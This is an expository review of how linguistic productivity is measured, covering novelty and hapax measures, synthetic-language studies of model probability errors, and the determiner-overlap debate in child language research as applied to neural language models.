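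The same caution applies to grammatical patterns. If "a ferret" occurs once in a sample of someone's writing, the writer may still have heard it a hundred times. Because P measures only what is new to the sample, it can't show whether a combination is new to the speaker, which is what matters for productivity.

### Related measures in generated text

Recent studies of generated text mostly use measures related to P. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) uses the share of types that occur once, dividing by the number of types instead of tokens. If the 1,000 tokens of "a NOUN" contained 200 different nouns, 80 of them seen once, this share would be 40%, compared with a P of 8%.

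Other studies look at the whole curve of types against tokens. Under Heaps' law, the number of types grows as K × N^β, where N is the number of tokens, K and β depend on the text, and β is below 1. The slope of this curve, and so P, is β times the number of types divided by the number of tokens. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, found that generated text follows the law only in a narrow range of temperatures. The best temperature is close to 1 for most base models and higher for instruction-tuned models. P therefore depends on the decoding method, as novelty rates do.

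*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found more types per token in ordinary human text than in generated text, for both single words and longer sequences. Frequencies also fell more steeply with rank in the generated text, especially for longer sequences. The difference remained after removing items seen once, so misspellings and one-off uses probably do not explain it. But the lowest ratio of types to tokens was in a human work, Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, which uses each of its sentences twice, so a low ratio need not mean that a writer lacks grammar.

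P would not reveal that a program only repeats stored sentences. As long as the program's output is much shorter than its store, the output contains about as many words that occur only once as new human text of the same length. P falls below the human level only when the program begins to run out of unused sentences.

### A language with known probabilities

All these measures estimate how much probability goes to unseen items in total, but not how it is divided among them. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) gives two examples of sentences that have probably never occurred in any sample of English. One describes a pond "filled to the brim with Diet Coke", and the other begins "Certain nak indicate liberationing". A good model should give the pond sentence a much higher probability, but nobody knows the correct probability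 for either.

LeBrun and colleagues solved this problem by replacing English with a language whose probabilities they could calculate. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text, and then treated this model as the source of an artificial language. The probability it gives a sentence is by definition the true one. "So what's going to happen?" has a probability of about one in 36 million, and a sentence about fisheries in a global financial crisis has about one in 10¹⁸.
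2. They generated a million sentences from the source and trained new models on them, including an LSTM and two sizes of GPT-2.
3. They generated another 500,000 sentences and compared the probability that each new model gave them with the true one. The error is ln p(model) − ln p(true), so an error of −2.3 means that the model gave a sentence a tenth of its true probability.

The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. By about the fifth pass through the data, GPT-2 estimated the probabilities of its training sentences with almost no error, whether they were rare or common, but its error on unseen sentences remained. It therefore gave attested and unattested sentences different probabilities even when the source gave them the same one, which is a sign of memorisation that counting novel outputs cannot detect.

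Part of the shortfall is inevitable. Suppose a source writes two sentences, each half the time, and a model gives them probabilities of 60% and 30% and gives the remaining 10% to nonsense. The errors in log probability are +0.18 and −0.51, which average −0.16. Any model that doesn't match the source perfectly has a negative average error on sentences drawn from the source. The informative findings are therefore that the error grew with rarity and was larger for unseen sentences. Longer sentences are usually rarer and give errors more chances to add up, but LeBrun and colleagues found that the error grew faster with length than this accumulation would predict.

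### Where the missing probability went

Probabilities must add up to 1, so a model that gives some sentences too little probability gives others too much. LeBrun and colleagues found no sign that the excess went to the most common sentences. They then made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, one at a time, by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token, which produced 15 million sequences. The model's probabilities were about right after a few changes and too high after more. The model gave too little probability to rare sentences from the source and too much to heavily altered sequences that were equally rare under the source. It also gave too much to strings of random tokens.

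LeBrun and colleagues trained further models on 30 million sentences, with 500,000 new ones in each round. The error on unseen sentences fell at first and then levelled off above zero. They show the size of the errors only in graphs, but they also report perplexity. The medium GPT-2's perplexity fell from 25.42 with a million sentences to 21.60 with 30 million, which makes a typical 20-token sentence roughly 26 times as probable. The LSTM's fell only from 36.53 to 35.01. A medium GPT-2 already trained on real web text reached 20.87 after training on the million artificial sentences, but it still gave most unseen sentences too little probability.

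These results show why a novelty rate can be right for the wrong reasons. The figures in the next table are invented. The second model is the first with its least probable words removed before sampling, as in top-40 sampling.

| Share of generated combinations | Source | Model, all words allowed | Model, improbable words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| Unattested and well formed | 7.9% | 5% | 3.9% |
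| Unattested and ill formed | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Novelty rate | 8% | 8% | 4% |

When all words are allowed, the model's novelty rate is exactly right, but more than a third of its new combinations are mistakes. Excluding improbable words removes most of the mistakes but halves the novelty rate. The model gives well-formed new combinations 5% of the probability when they should get 7.9%, which can't be seen from either novelty rate.

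### What an artificial language leaves out

In the study by LeBrun and colleagues, "well formed" means only that a sentence came from the source, a neural network of modest size that generated sentences such as one about a woman and "her husband, elizabeth bailey". LeBrun and colleagues expected their task to be easier than learning English, since most of the models trained on these sentences had the same design as the source. The errors were smaller when the source spread its probability more evenly, so the result depends on how a language distributes probability, and they think real language is probably more structured than theirs. Their largest model was GPT-2 large, and much larger models may make smaller errors.

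In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) extracted a probabilistic grammar with 2.5 million rules from 500,000 parsed sentences from books, then generated 7.5 million sentences from it to train small models. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest perplexity that any model could reach, which was 183.1. A small GPT-2-style model reached 192.8, and the rank correlation between its probabilities and the true ones was 0.984.

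This looks much better than LeBrun and colleagues' result, but a small error on each word becomes a large one over a sentence. A perplexity 5% above the minimum means that a typical 20-token sentence receives only about a third of its true probability. The figure is approximate because Jumelet and Zuidema calculated the minimum from a sample of 1,100 tokens. A model can rank words almost perfectly and still give whole sentences too little probability. Jumelet and Zuidema's grammar also lost some of the connections between words found in real text. Similar models trained on the original book sentences had a much lower perplexity, 115.0 for the GPT-2 type, even though they had far fewer training sentences.

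No such check is possible for English because its true distribution is unknown. A model may have good average perplexity on held-out text and still make errors on rare sentences, and held-out text does not show how much probability the model gives to nonsense.

It is also unclear whose distribution should count as the true one. In Pierrehumbert and Granell's samples of 3 million words, the typical word seen once ranked about 187,000th in frequency in Wikipedia. A 60-year-old with a larger vocabulary than 95% of people that age knows about 96,000 words, counting inflected forms but not proper names. The right probability for "a piquette" therefore depends on whether the writer knows the vocabulary of winemaking.

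## How much determiner overlap would a productive grammar produce?

Researchers can't determine the true probabilities of English sentences, but they can use a few facts about a sample of speech to estimate roughly how many of its nouns a productive speaker would use with both "the" and "a". Overlap is the share of noun types that occur with both determiners, among those that occur with at least one. If a child says "the dog", "a dog", "the cup", "the ball" and "a minute", one of the four noun types occurs with both, so the overlap is 25%.

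### Low overlap in children's speech

In 1986 the psychologist Virginia Valian concluded that six two-year-olds had an adult category of determiners. Her evidence was that the children put determiners before adjectives and nouns, never used one on its own and never used two in a row. *Syntactic categories in the speech of young children* (Pine and Martindale, 1996) argued that these criteria were too lenient. A child could meet them with a few partly fixed patterns, such as "That's a X" for naming things and "on the X" for saying where things are, without treating "a" and "the" as members of the same category.

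Pine and Martindale therefore measured overlap. If a child has a single category of determiners, learning to use a noun with "a" should at once allow the child to use it with "the". They compared seven children with their caregivers, trying to control for the amount of speech and the range of nouns. In the first recordings, when the children were between 13 and 28 months old, their overlap was significantly lower than the caregivers'. In the second, at 25 to 30 months, the difference for nouns was no longer significant. Pine and Martindale cautiously concluded that limited patterns might fit the data better than an adult-like category. A year later, Pine and Elena Lieven reported overlap between 0 and 23% in eleven children. Meylan, Frank and Levy (2013) write in *Modeling the Development of Determiner Productivity in Children's Early Speech* that Pine and Lieven considered this extremely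 low for a productive speaker.

But adults can score just as low. Yang (2013), in *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*, reports that only 25.2% of singular nouns in the Brown Corpus, a collection of printed English, occur with both determiners. Some two-year-olds score higher, even though they don't know more grammar than professional writers.

### The chance for a single noun

A noun that occurs once in a sample can't contribute to overlap, even if the speaker's grammar is productive. A noun that occurs several times may still appear with only one determiner, because some nouns are used mostly with one, as "bathroom" is with "the". Determiner bias, written b, is the share of determiner-noun tokens in which a noun takes its more frequent determiner. Vázquez Martínez and Yang give b as 0.82 for COCA, a billion-word corpus of American English.

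Suppose a speaker uses a noun k times and chooses the determiner independently each time. The chance of choosing the preferred determiner every time is b^k, and the chance of choosing the other one every time is (1 − b)^k. What remains is the chance of using both:

1 − b^k − (1 − b)^k.

| Uses of the noun (k) | Chance of both determiners, b = 0.82 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
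| 20 | 0.98 |

A person with a perfect command of English who uses a noun twice will therefore use it with both determiners less than a third of the time. The figures also fit Valian and colleagues' finding that more than 80% of nouns used at least six times occurred with both. The formula gives 70% for exactly six uses, and the percentage rises with each additional use.

### Averaging over all the nouns

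In a real sample, some nouns occur more often than others, so Yang took noun frequencies from Zipf's law. In a sample of S tokens and N noun types, the noun of rank r has probability p = 1 / (r × H_N), with H_N as defined earlier.

Any one token is this noun with its less frequent determiner with probability (1 − b)p. The chance that this never happens in S tokens is (1 − (1 − b)p)^S. Similarly, the chance that the noun never occurs with its preferred determiner is (1 − bp)^S. Subtracting both from 1 removes the samples without the noun twice, so they have to be added back once:

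chance of both = 1 − (1 − (1 − b)p)^S − (1 − bp)^S + (1 − p)^S.

The expected overlap is the average of this value over all N nouns. The formulas in Yang and in Vázquez Martínez and Yang are longer but reduce to this one.

For the earlier example of 1,000 tokens and 100 nouns, a bias of 0.82 gives these values:

| Rank of noun | Expected uses | Chance of both determiners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 193 | 1.00 |
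| 10 | 19 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.23 |
| Average over all 100 nouns | 10 | 0.54 |

If the same speaker spreads 1,000 tokens over 400 nouns, the expected overlap falls from 54% to 16%, with no change in grammar. Overlap therefore depends heavily on how many times the average noun occurs. Across Yang's samples, the correlation between overlap and average occurrences per noun was 0.986.

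### Children, printed English and a chimpanzee

Yang compared expected and observed overlap in recordings of six American children, in three samples that pooled the children's earliest phrases, and in the Brown Corpus. To test memorisation, Yang also simulated a child who stores every determiner-noun pair in 1.1 million utterances addressed to children and draws from them in proportion to their frequency. The table shows four of the samples, plus one from Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught signs from American Sign Language. Nim's "determiners" were the signs "more" and "give" when followed by another sign.

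| Sample | Tokens | Types | Expected overlap | Observed overlap | Memory simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naomi | 884 | 349 | 21.8% | 19.8% | 16.6% |
| Adam | 3,729 | 780 | 33.7% | 32.3% | 27.5% |
| Nina | 4,542 | 660 | 45.1% | 46.7% | 28.6% |
| Brown Corpus | 20,650 | 4,664 | 26.5% | 25.2% | |
| Nim, "more" or "give" | 1,215 | 67 | 88.0% | 44.8% | |

The observed values for people are close to the expected ones, and the memory simulation scored below the children in all nine samples of child speech. Yang concluded that memory cannot substitute for grammar even at the start of language learning. Nim had a higher overlap than five of the six children, but he used so few signs so often that a productive signer would have reached 88%. The test can therefore reject a speaker even when the overlap is high.

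### Does child speech follow Zipf's law?

Yang's argument had circulated as a manuscript since 2010, and Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues (2013) responded to that version in *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?*. They accepted that overlap depends on sample size but raised three objections.

The comparison with the Brown Corpus was unfair because that corpus contains between 5 and 16 times as many different nouns as the children's samples, so many more of its nouns are rare. The recordings also covered an average of 27 months per child, and two children were already five by the end, so any early lack of productivity would be hard to see. Yang's published paper includes pooled samples of the children's first phrases, and they fit the formula too. However, pooling creates overlap. If one child only says "the dog" and another only says "a dog", "dog" appears with both determiners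 in the pooled sample.

The third objection is that, in all six children's recordings, the frequencies of the ten most common nouns fell less steeply than Zipf's law predicts. A flatter distribution leaves more tokens for the less common nouns, which raises the expected overlap. In the extreme case, where each of 100 nouns occurs exactly ten times, the expected overlap is 86% instead of 54%. Yang reports a good fit over the whole range of nouns, with an average slope of −0.98 on logarithmic scales, where the ideal is −1, but the overall slope can be close to the ideal even when the top ten nouns fit poorly.

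Pine and colleagues compared children with their caregivers instead of relying on Zipf's law. They used the Manchester Corpus, a year of recordings of twelve English children from about the age of two. For each child, they drew a sample from the caregiver's speech that had the same nouns with the same frequencies as the child's sample, and they repeated the draw 100 times. They left out nouns that either speaker had used only once with a determiner, since these can't show overlap.

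The children's overlap was 14 to 18 percentage points below their caregivers' in each of five stages of development. In the first stage, which ended when a child had used 50 nouns with a determiner, the averages were 34% for children and 49% for caregivers. Pine and colleagues also compared each child's first stage with their later speech, again matching the nouns and their frequencies. The children's overlap rose from 37% to 50%, while the caregivers' stayed at 51%.

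These results are the best evidence in the dispute for gradual development, but the sampling method may exaggerate them. A child's four uses of "ball" in a short early stage may all come from one conversation, and speakers often use the same determiner throughout a conversation. Vázquez Martínez and Yang found that when one adult picks up a noun another has just used, the determiner changes only about 21.5% of the time. Pine and colleagues kept such runs intact in the smaller sample, which was usually the child's early speech. Drawing tokens at random from a larger pool breaks up the runs, so both determiners are more likely to appear.

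Pine and colleagues also mention that adults may use the same nouns in a wider range of situations, but they consider this a less plausible explanation for the change within the same child. They allow that a child may have the adult category from the beginning but need evidence from the input about how freely to use it.

### Separating memorised pairs from productivity

A child's overlap can rise because the child's grammar has become more abstract, or because the child has by then heard both "the ball" and "a ball" and repeats them. Meylan and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates the two influences separately. In this model, a child's tendency to use a noun with "the" has the average value

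(μ₀ × ν + η × r) / (ν + η × n),

where n is the number of times the child has heard the noun with either determiner and r is the number of times it was with "the". The parameter μ₀ is the child's general preference for "the" across all nouns, and η measures how well the child retains what it has heard about each noun. The parameter ν measures productivity. It acts like extra experience with the noun, which the child infers from other nouns.

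Suppose a child has heard "the ferret" ten times and "a ferret" never, and μ₀ and η are both 0.5. With ν = 0, the formula gives "the" a probability of 5/5 = 1, so the child never says "a ferret". With ν = 2, the probability is 6/7, so the child uses "a" about 14% of the time. With ν = 20, it is 15/25, so the child uses "a" 40% of the time. A child with a very high ν would ignore which determiner each noun usually takes and say things like "a sky" too often.

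To fill the gaps in the recordings, Meylan and colleagues assumed that a child hears 822 determiner-noun pairs a day, distributed like the recorded ones. The first version of the model, in 2013, showed no clear change with age in six children. Meylan and colleagues later applied a revised version to 27 children, including the child in the Speechome corpus, which consists of very dense recordings of one household. They split each child's speech into an earlier and a later half and estimated how ν changed between them.

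Meylan and colleagues required 99.9% certainty because they were making so many comparisons. Only the Speechome child showed an increase in productivity by that standard, and only in three of the four versions of the data. Three more children showed an increase at the 95% level in at least one version. Increases tended to occur in the children with the earliest recordings. Productivity seemed to decrease in several older children, which Meylan and colleagues tentatively interpret as a retreat from overgeneralisation. These findings favour the gradual view, but the evidence that productivity rises with age comes mostly from one child.

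Vázquez Martínez and Yang object that the model fails to converge in most of the cases under study because the data are too sparse. A model of this kind converges when separate runs of the estimation procedure reach the same answer. Meylan and colleagues report in their supplement that all the comparisons of earlier and later halves converged. But one of the supplement's tables marks only 11 of the 27 children as meeting the convergence criterion, so the paper's wording gives the objection some basis. The main text instead describes the estimates of ν for the other 16 children as imprecise, with ranges so wide that Meylan and colleagues left them out of the main graphs. In either case, we can learn little from the model about those 16 children.

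### Twelve children and their caretakers

Vázquez Martínez and Yang reanalyzed data from the twelve Manchester children using the expected-overlap formula. They measured b, the preference for one determiner, in each speaker's own sample instead of assuming a fixed value.

| Speakers | Average bias | Observed overlap | Expected overlap | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.834 | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.527 |
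| Caretakers | 0.815 | 0.301 | 0.320 | 0.191 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Vázquez Martínez and Yang conclude that both groups use determiners productively. They attribute the caretakers' higher overlap to caretakers talking more than children. On average, a caretaker used each noun with a determiner 6.2 times, and a child did so 4.2 times.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially with only twelve pairs of speakers. The favoured hypothesis here is that there is no difference, so a small or noisy sample makes it easier to confirm. A better check is a 95% confidence interval for the average difference, calculated from the published values for each speaker. For the children, this runs from about 2 percentage points below the expected overlap to 4 points above it, and for the caretakers from about 5 points below to 1 above. A large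 average shortfall is therefore unlikely if the expected values are right. Some individuals fit less well. One child, Carl, had an overlap of 39% against an expected 49%, and another child's caretaker had 28% against an expected 42%.

The expected values are also less certain than the interval suggests, because they depend strongly on b. Yang (2013) used Zipf's law to approximate the odds between a noun's two determiners as 2 to 1, or b = 0.67. Recalculating the Manchester figures with those odds raises the children's average expected overlap from 24% to about 33%. All twelve children would then have less overlap than expected, by 8 points on average. But the caretakers would also be about 11 points below their expected overlap, and their grammar is not in doubt, so odds of 2 to 1 are probably wrong for this corpus. Whether the children appear productive still depends on b, which the two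 papers treat differently.

When b is measured in each sample, small samples make it look too high and the expected overlap too low. A noun that occurs once always counts as having taken its preferred determiner. If a speaker chose determiners by tossing a coin, nouns used twice would have an average measured bias of 0.75, although the true value is 0.5.

A more serious problem arises with a speaker who knows every noun with only one determiner. This speaker's bias is 1, so the expected overlap is 0, which matches the observed overlap, and the speaker passes the test. Vázquez Martínez and Yang recognise this problem in four language models that chose the same determiner almost everywhere, and they discount those results. Using a fixed value of b, such as the 0.82 from COCA, would expose such a speaker.

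### A lookup table that passes the test

A learner with a good memory could pass the test even with a fixed b. The following argument is directly relevant to the published debate but does not come from it.

A program could store two numbers for each noun, its frequency in the training data and the proportion of its uses with "the" as opposed to "a". To produce a phrase, it would sample a noun by frequency, then a determiner by that noun's proportion. It would have no category of nouns and no link between "the NOUN" and "a NOUN". If its training data contained "a blicket" but not "the blicket", it would never produce "the blicket", however often "a blicket" appeared.

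If a noun's stored proportions are 82% and 18%, the probability that the program uses it with both determiners in k uses is 1 − 0.82^k − 0.18^k, the same as for a productive speaker with the same preferences. The formula for the whole sample depends only on the noun frequencies, the bias and the assumption that each choice is independent, and all three are the same for the program and the speaker. The program's expected overlap therefore equals the speaker's, and a larger sample would not distinguish them.

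Real nouns differ in how strongly they favor one determiner, but this doesn't help distinguish the program from a productive speaker. Suppose half the nouns always take the same determiner and the other half take their preferred one 64% of the time. If all the nouns are equally frequent, the average bias is 82%. In ten uses of each noun, the overlap would be about 49%, well below the 86% expected if every noun had an 82% bias. The overlap would be the same for the program and for a productive speaker whose topics happened to produce these biases.

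Yang's memory simulation also drew from stored pairs, but it produced too little overlap, possibly because its store came from a limited sample of speech. If a noun appears m times in that sample and its true bias is 0.82, the simulation's chance of producing it with both determiners in two uses averages 0.295 × (1 − 1/m), compared with 0.295 for a productive speaker.

| Times the program has met the noun (m) | Chance of both determiners in two uses |
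|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.29 |

A noun the program has met once can never show overlap, but after a hundred encounters the difference from a productive speaker is negligible.

The simulation also matched each child's sample in number of tokens but not in number of different nouns. It drew on the vocabulary of many adults, which is likely to be wider than one child's. Nina's 4,542 tokens contained 660 different nouns. By Yang's formula, a fully productive speaker who spread the same number of tokens over about 1,100 nouns would have an overlap of 28.6%, the simulation's score. Its low scores may therefore be partly due to a larger vocabulary, the same confound that Pine and colleagues identified in the comparison with the Brown Corpus.

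Limited data is a much smaller obstacle to memorisation for a neural language model than for a child. At the rate Meylan and colleagues assume, 20 determiner-noun pairs per thousand words, a training corpus of 100 million words contains about two million pairs. If these follow Zipf's law over 50,000 nouns, the thousandth most common noun appears in about 175 of them. A model that stored only the proportion of each noun's uses with each determiner would have reliable proportions for nearly all the nouns in a child's vocabulary.

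If a noun appears with only one determiner in the training data, the program will never use it with the other, however long it runs, but a productive speaker sometimes will. Checking this requires exact counts of the determiner-noun pairs the learner has encountered. Meylan and colleagues had to estimate these counts for children, but a researcher can look them up in an open training corpus.

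## Do language models pass the determiner tests given to children?

Researchers began using these tests on neural networks in 2017. In *Assessing the Linguistic Productivity of Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, Phillips and Hodas (2017) asked whether a network without built-in grammar could combine determiners and nouns productively, before anyone used such networks to model children. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it from the compressed version. Theirs compressed utterances of up to ten words into 20 numbers, which they argued were too few for the network to memorise each sentence.

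The training text was about 930,000 utterances that adults addressed to American children. Phillips and Hodas kept the 3,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with one placeholder. For comparison, they also generated text with a bigram and a trigram model. The table shows results for adult speech, the bigram and trigram models, and the best of their three autoencoders.

| Source of text | Noun types | Determiner-noun tokens | Expected overlap | Observed overlap |
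|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,390 | 34,138 | 77.5% | 59.3% |
| Autoencoder | 816 | 31,181 | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| Bigram model | 1,780 | 5,177 | 17.6% | 28.6% |
| Trigram model | 2,506 | 4,595 | 11.2% | 22.1% |

The autoencoder's overlap almost exactly matched the adults', but its task was to repeat what adults had said, and a perfect copy would score 59.3%. It also used fewer nouns and repeated each more often, about 38 times compared with 25 for the adults, which should have raised its overlap. Its overlap was 31 points below the expected value, while the adults' was 18 points below. The n-gram models had much lower overlap because, as Phillips and Hodas point out, they spread a few thousand phrases over many nouns. Both n-gram models exceeded their expected overlap.

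The expected value is probably wrong, since adults miss it by 18 points. Phillips and Hodas suspected that the limited vocabulary and a poor fit to Zipf's law caused the error. Another likely reason is that they gave every noun the same odds, 60.7% "the" and 39.3% "a", which are the overall frequencies of the two words. Individual nouns favor one of the two words more strongly than that. With the determiner bias of 0.82 from COCA, the same formula gives a little over 60% for the adults, close to their actual score.

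The autoencoder did produce new pairs. Given a sentence ending in "these apples", it wrote "the dada", which was not in its input. But it also wrote "let put put the over over here", and the part-of-speech tagger counted "the over" as a determiner and a noun. Phillips and Hodas concluded that it was unclear whether matching the adults' overlap proves productivity.

### A network trained on parents' speech

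A closer comparison with children requires a network trained on speech to children and tested on what those children said. Alhama, Foushee and colleagues built such a network in *Linguistic Productivity* (2023) and extended the analysis in *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations* (2024). Their recordings come from the Language Development Project, which filmed 64 children in the Chicago area at home for 90 minutes every four months, from 14 to 58 months of age.

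The network was a very small transformer that learned to predict hidden words. Because one family's recordings contain too little text, Alhama and colleagues pooled the speech of all the parents. They trained the network on everything recorded up to a given age, then tested it on the children's utterances from that age. In "Where is the stroller", for example, they hid "the" and recorded the word the network gave the highest probability. After training on all 2.5 million words, it filled the gap with a determiner 83% of the time and with the child's own determiner 65% of the time. Some mismatches are equally good English, such as "I see the moon" where the child said "I see a moon".

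In the 2023 paper, the network's overlap was closer to the children's than to the parents'. But overlap is unreliable for toddlers, who say few determiner-noun phrases in a 90-minute session. Alhama and colleagues therefore also used a simpler measure, the age at which a speaker first uses at least two different nouns with both "a" and "the" in one session. Of the 64 children, 63 reached this point, at about 30 months on average, roughly nine months after their first determiner. The network also reached it at about 30 months on average, and the correlation between a child's age at this point and the network's, when trained on that child's sentences, was 0.71.

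Part of this correlation is built into the method. The network fills gaps in the child's own sentences, so if a child hardly uses any noun twice in a session, neither the child nor the network can meet the criterion. If a child talks a lot, both have a chance to meet it early. Alhama and colleagues checked for this and found that 53 of the 63 children had already used two nouns at least twice in an earlier session without meeting the criterion. They also drew random samples from each child's onset session, no larger than that child's biggest earlier session. The children met the criterion in 20% of these samples and the network in 18%.

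Alhama and colleagues compare the 20% pass rate with a rate of zero in earlier sessions, but that earlier rate is zero by definition, because the onset is the first session that meets the criterion. The other 80% of the samples failed, which suggests that much of the apparent onset comes from children talking more.

The match in age is also less meaningful than it looks. By "30 months", the network had trained on about 1.1 million words from 64 families, while a child hears 10 to 30 million words by the age of three. If the project had filmed twice as many families, the network would have had twice as much text at every age and might have met the criterion earlier.

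### New pairs and incomplete recordings

Children could meet the criterion by remembering "a car", "the car", "a bottle" and "the bottle" from their parents. Alhama and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that the parent had not used in any recording up to that point. Children who met the criterion early also tended to produce such a pair early (r = 0.64).

The recordings capture only a tiny part of what a child hears. Twelve visits of 90 minutes are 18 hours, about one waking hour in a thousand between 14 and 58 months. A parent who never says "the pineapple" on film may say it every week off camera. Vázquez Martínez and Yang raise this objection to the onset criterion, and Alhama and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated the number of new pairs. Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, makes the general point that the absence of an expression is informative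 only if a speaker had an opportunity to use it.

The network was meant to fill this gap because its input is completely known. It produced pairs that none of the 64 parents had used in the recordings up to that age, such as "a daffodil" and "a boyfriend". "Daffodil" occurs three times in the network's training data, never with "a". McCoy and colleagues had found similar pairs in text from larger models. The network also wrote "Sylva has a flu", which most English speakers would not say. Its first new pair, like the children's, tended to come early when it met the onset criterion early (r = 0.58).

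These pairs show that a learner without built-in categories, trained on a modest amount of speech to children, can choose a determiner for a noun it has never seen with that determiner. This weakens the argument that children must start with a category of determiners, but the recordings of each child are still incomplete. Alhama and colleagues argue that the parallels between child and network support the view that children also go beyond their input. However, the same parallels would appear if the children were repeating phrases from unrecorded days, because children who talk more would reach both milestones sooner, and the network's results depend on the same utterances.

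The new pairs also don't show how the network chose a determiner. Its input was the whole utterance, and Alhama and colleagues acknowledge that other words may have influenced the choice. "That's a" and "have a" are common in speech to children, so the network could have filled the gap in "That's ___ daffodil" mostly from the word before it. In one example, "You just call him an idiot", the noun does not occur in the training data, so the network must have relied on the rest of the sentence or on pieces of the word "idiot".

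To test a simpler explanation, Alhama and colleagues ran an n-gram model on the same gaps. It used the words on either side of the gap, or only the word after it when the training data lacked that combination. It was less productive than both the children and the transformer. This counts against a simple lookup of neighbouring words, but the model was probably at a disadvantage. If it always picks the most frequent determiner, it gives a noun the same determiner every time it uses only the noun, which produces no overlap. A lookup that picked "the" and "a" in proportion to their frequency with each noun would come closer to the children.

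The network also differs from a child because it was trained on the parents' pooled speech. Zhao finds that article use varies systematically between recording sources, even after accounting for the noun and its role in the sentence. The network therefore learned from a mixture of habits that no child in the study heard.

### "The" before "a"

A network might reach the same final state as a child by a different route. In *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*, La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues (2025) compared the order in which determiners appear. They counted "the", "a" or "an", and missing determiners in the speech of four children, starting at 18 to 22 months, and in text from 15 checkpoints of Pythia-70m, a small language model. At each checkpoint, the model continued the same 100 lines of a parent's speech by up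 to 20 tokens, always choosing the most probable token.

At first, the children left out many determiners and used "a" more often than "the". At its earliest checkpoint, after 128 training steps, Pythia used "the" as its only determiner. Both the children and the model ended up using the two about equally often.

The early model text, however, repeats "the" instead of listing noun phrases. After the line "okay here you go", Pythia wrote "and the, and the the the the" and so on. La Fiandra and colleagues counted each "the" in such a string separately. In English "the" is about twice as common as "a" and "an" together, so a model that has learned only which words are frequent will tend to produce it. Always taking the most probable token then turns this preference into a 100% share for "the". La Fiandra and colleagues mention this possibility but did not check the probabilities Pythia gave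 to "the" and "a".

The children's preference for "a" needs a different explanation, since they hear "the" more often. La Fiandra and colleagues suggest that "the" is harder to understand because it refers to a particular thing that the listener can identify. They cite an experiment in which a person asked for "the ball" but could see only one of two identical balls. Infants of 19 months expected a second person to hand over the ball the asker could see, while infants of 14 months accepted either.

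The study found a difference between these learners, but it concerns the order of two words and comes from one model and four children. It did not record which nouns followed the determiners, so it cannot show whether the model or the children used determiners productively.

### Forty-five models in the children's place

Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) gave the overlap test to 45 models, most of them from the BabyLM project, which encourages people to train models on 10 or 100 million words, amounts closer to what a child hears. For every determiner-noun phrase that the twelve Manchester children had said, they had each model choose between "the" and "a" in the same place, given the preceding conversation. For models that predict hidden words, they compared the probabilities of the two determiners in the gap. For models that predict the next word, they compared the probabilities of the child's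 whole utterance with each determiner.

People can do a similar task. *Preschoolers*, a summary of research by Ying and colleagues, reports that adults who read snippets of conversation were equally good at guessing the determiners used by children aged two to five and by the children's mothers.

Researchers can calculate the overlap from a model's probabilities. Suppose a child says "ball" in three places, where the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to "the". The chance of "the" all three times is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, and the chance of "a" all three times is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the chance that "ball" appears with both determiners is 0.87. Averaging over all the nouns gives the observed overlap, and Yang's formula gives the overlap expected of a productive speaker. Neither step requires the training data, so researchers can apply the test to models whose data are secret.

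Vázquez Martínez and Yang added a second test, which measures whether a speaker uses determiners appropriately in conversation. When two people talk about the same thing, the context usually constrains the choice of determiner. If a mother offers to make a gate, a child who finds one may say "Found a gate", but if she asks whether the child has ever had an itch, the child can point and say "That's the itch". The test takes the cases in which a speaker repeats a noun the other person has just used, and measures how often the determiner changes. The share was 0.215 in 1,615 such cases between adults, 0.226 for the Manchester children and 0.200 for their caretakers. Neither the children's share nor the caretakers' differs significantly from the share between adults.

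On this measure, a speaker who tossed a coin would change the determiner half the time. If both speakers ignored the conversation and each noun had a bias of 0.82, they would differ 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 30% of the time. A program that looks up each noun's usual determiner would therefore probably do worse than people on this test, although it can pass the overlap test. But if half the nouns always took the same determiner and the other half took their preferred one 64% of the time, the rate of change would fall to 23%, which is hard to distinguish from human behaviour.

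### Which models pass

Thirty models passed the overlap test, meaning their overlap did not differ significantly from the expected value. Only two passed both tests. The table shows these two and some informative failures. The last column shows how often the model preferred the determiner the child had used.

| Speaker | Bias | Observed overlap | Expected overlap | Changes of determiner | Tests passed | Agreement with child |
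|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.834 | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.226 | both | |
| ltg-bert-bnc | 0.783 | 0.314 | 0.287 | 0.225 | both | 0.866 |
| roberta-base | 0.776 | 0.323 | 0.292 | 0.239 | both | 0.853 |
| t5-base | 0.753 | 0.347 | 0.304 | 0.239 | conversation | 0.846 |
| GPT-2 | 0.752 | 0.349 | 0.305 | 0.252 | neither | 0.835 |
| ltgbert-10m-2024 | 0.792 | 0.287 | 0.280 | 0.433 | overlap | 0.640 |
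| gpt-bert-babylm-small | 0.902 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.431 | overlap | 0.626 |
| BabyBERTa-2 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.497 | overlap | 0.580 |
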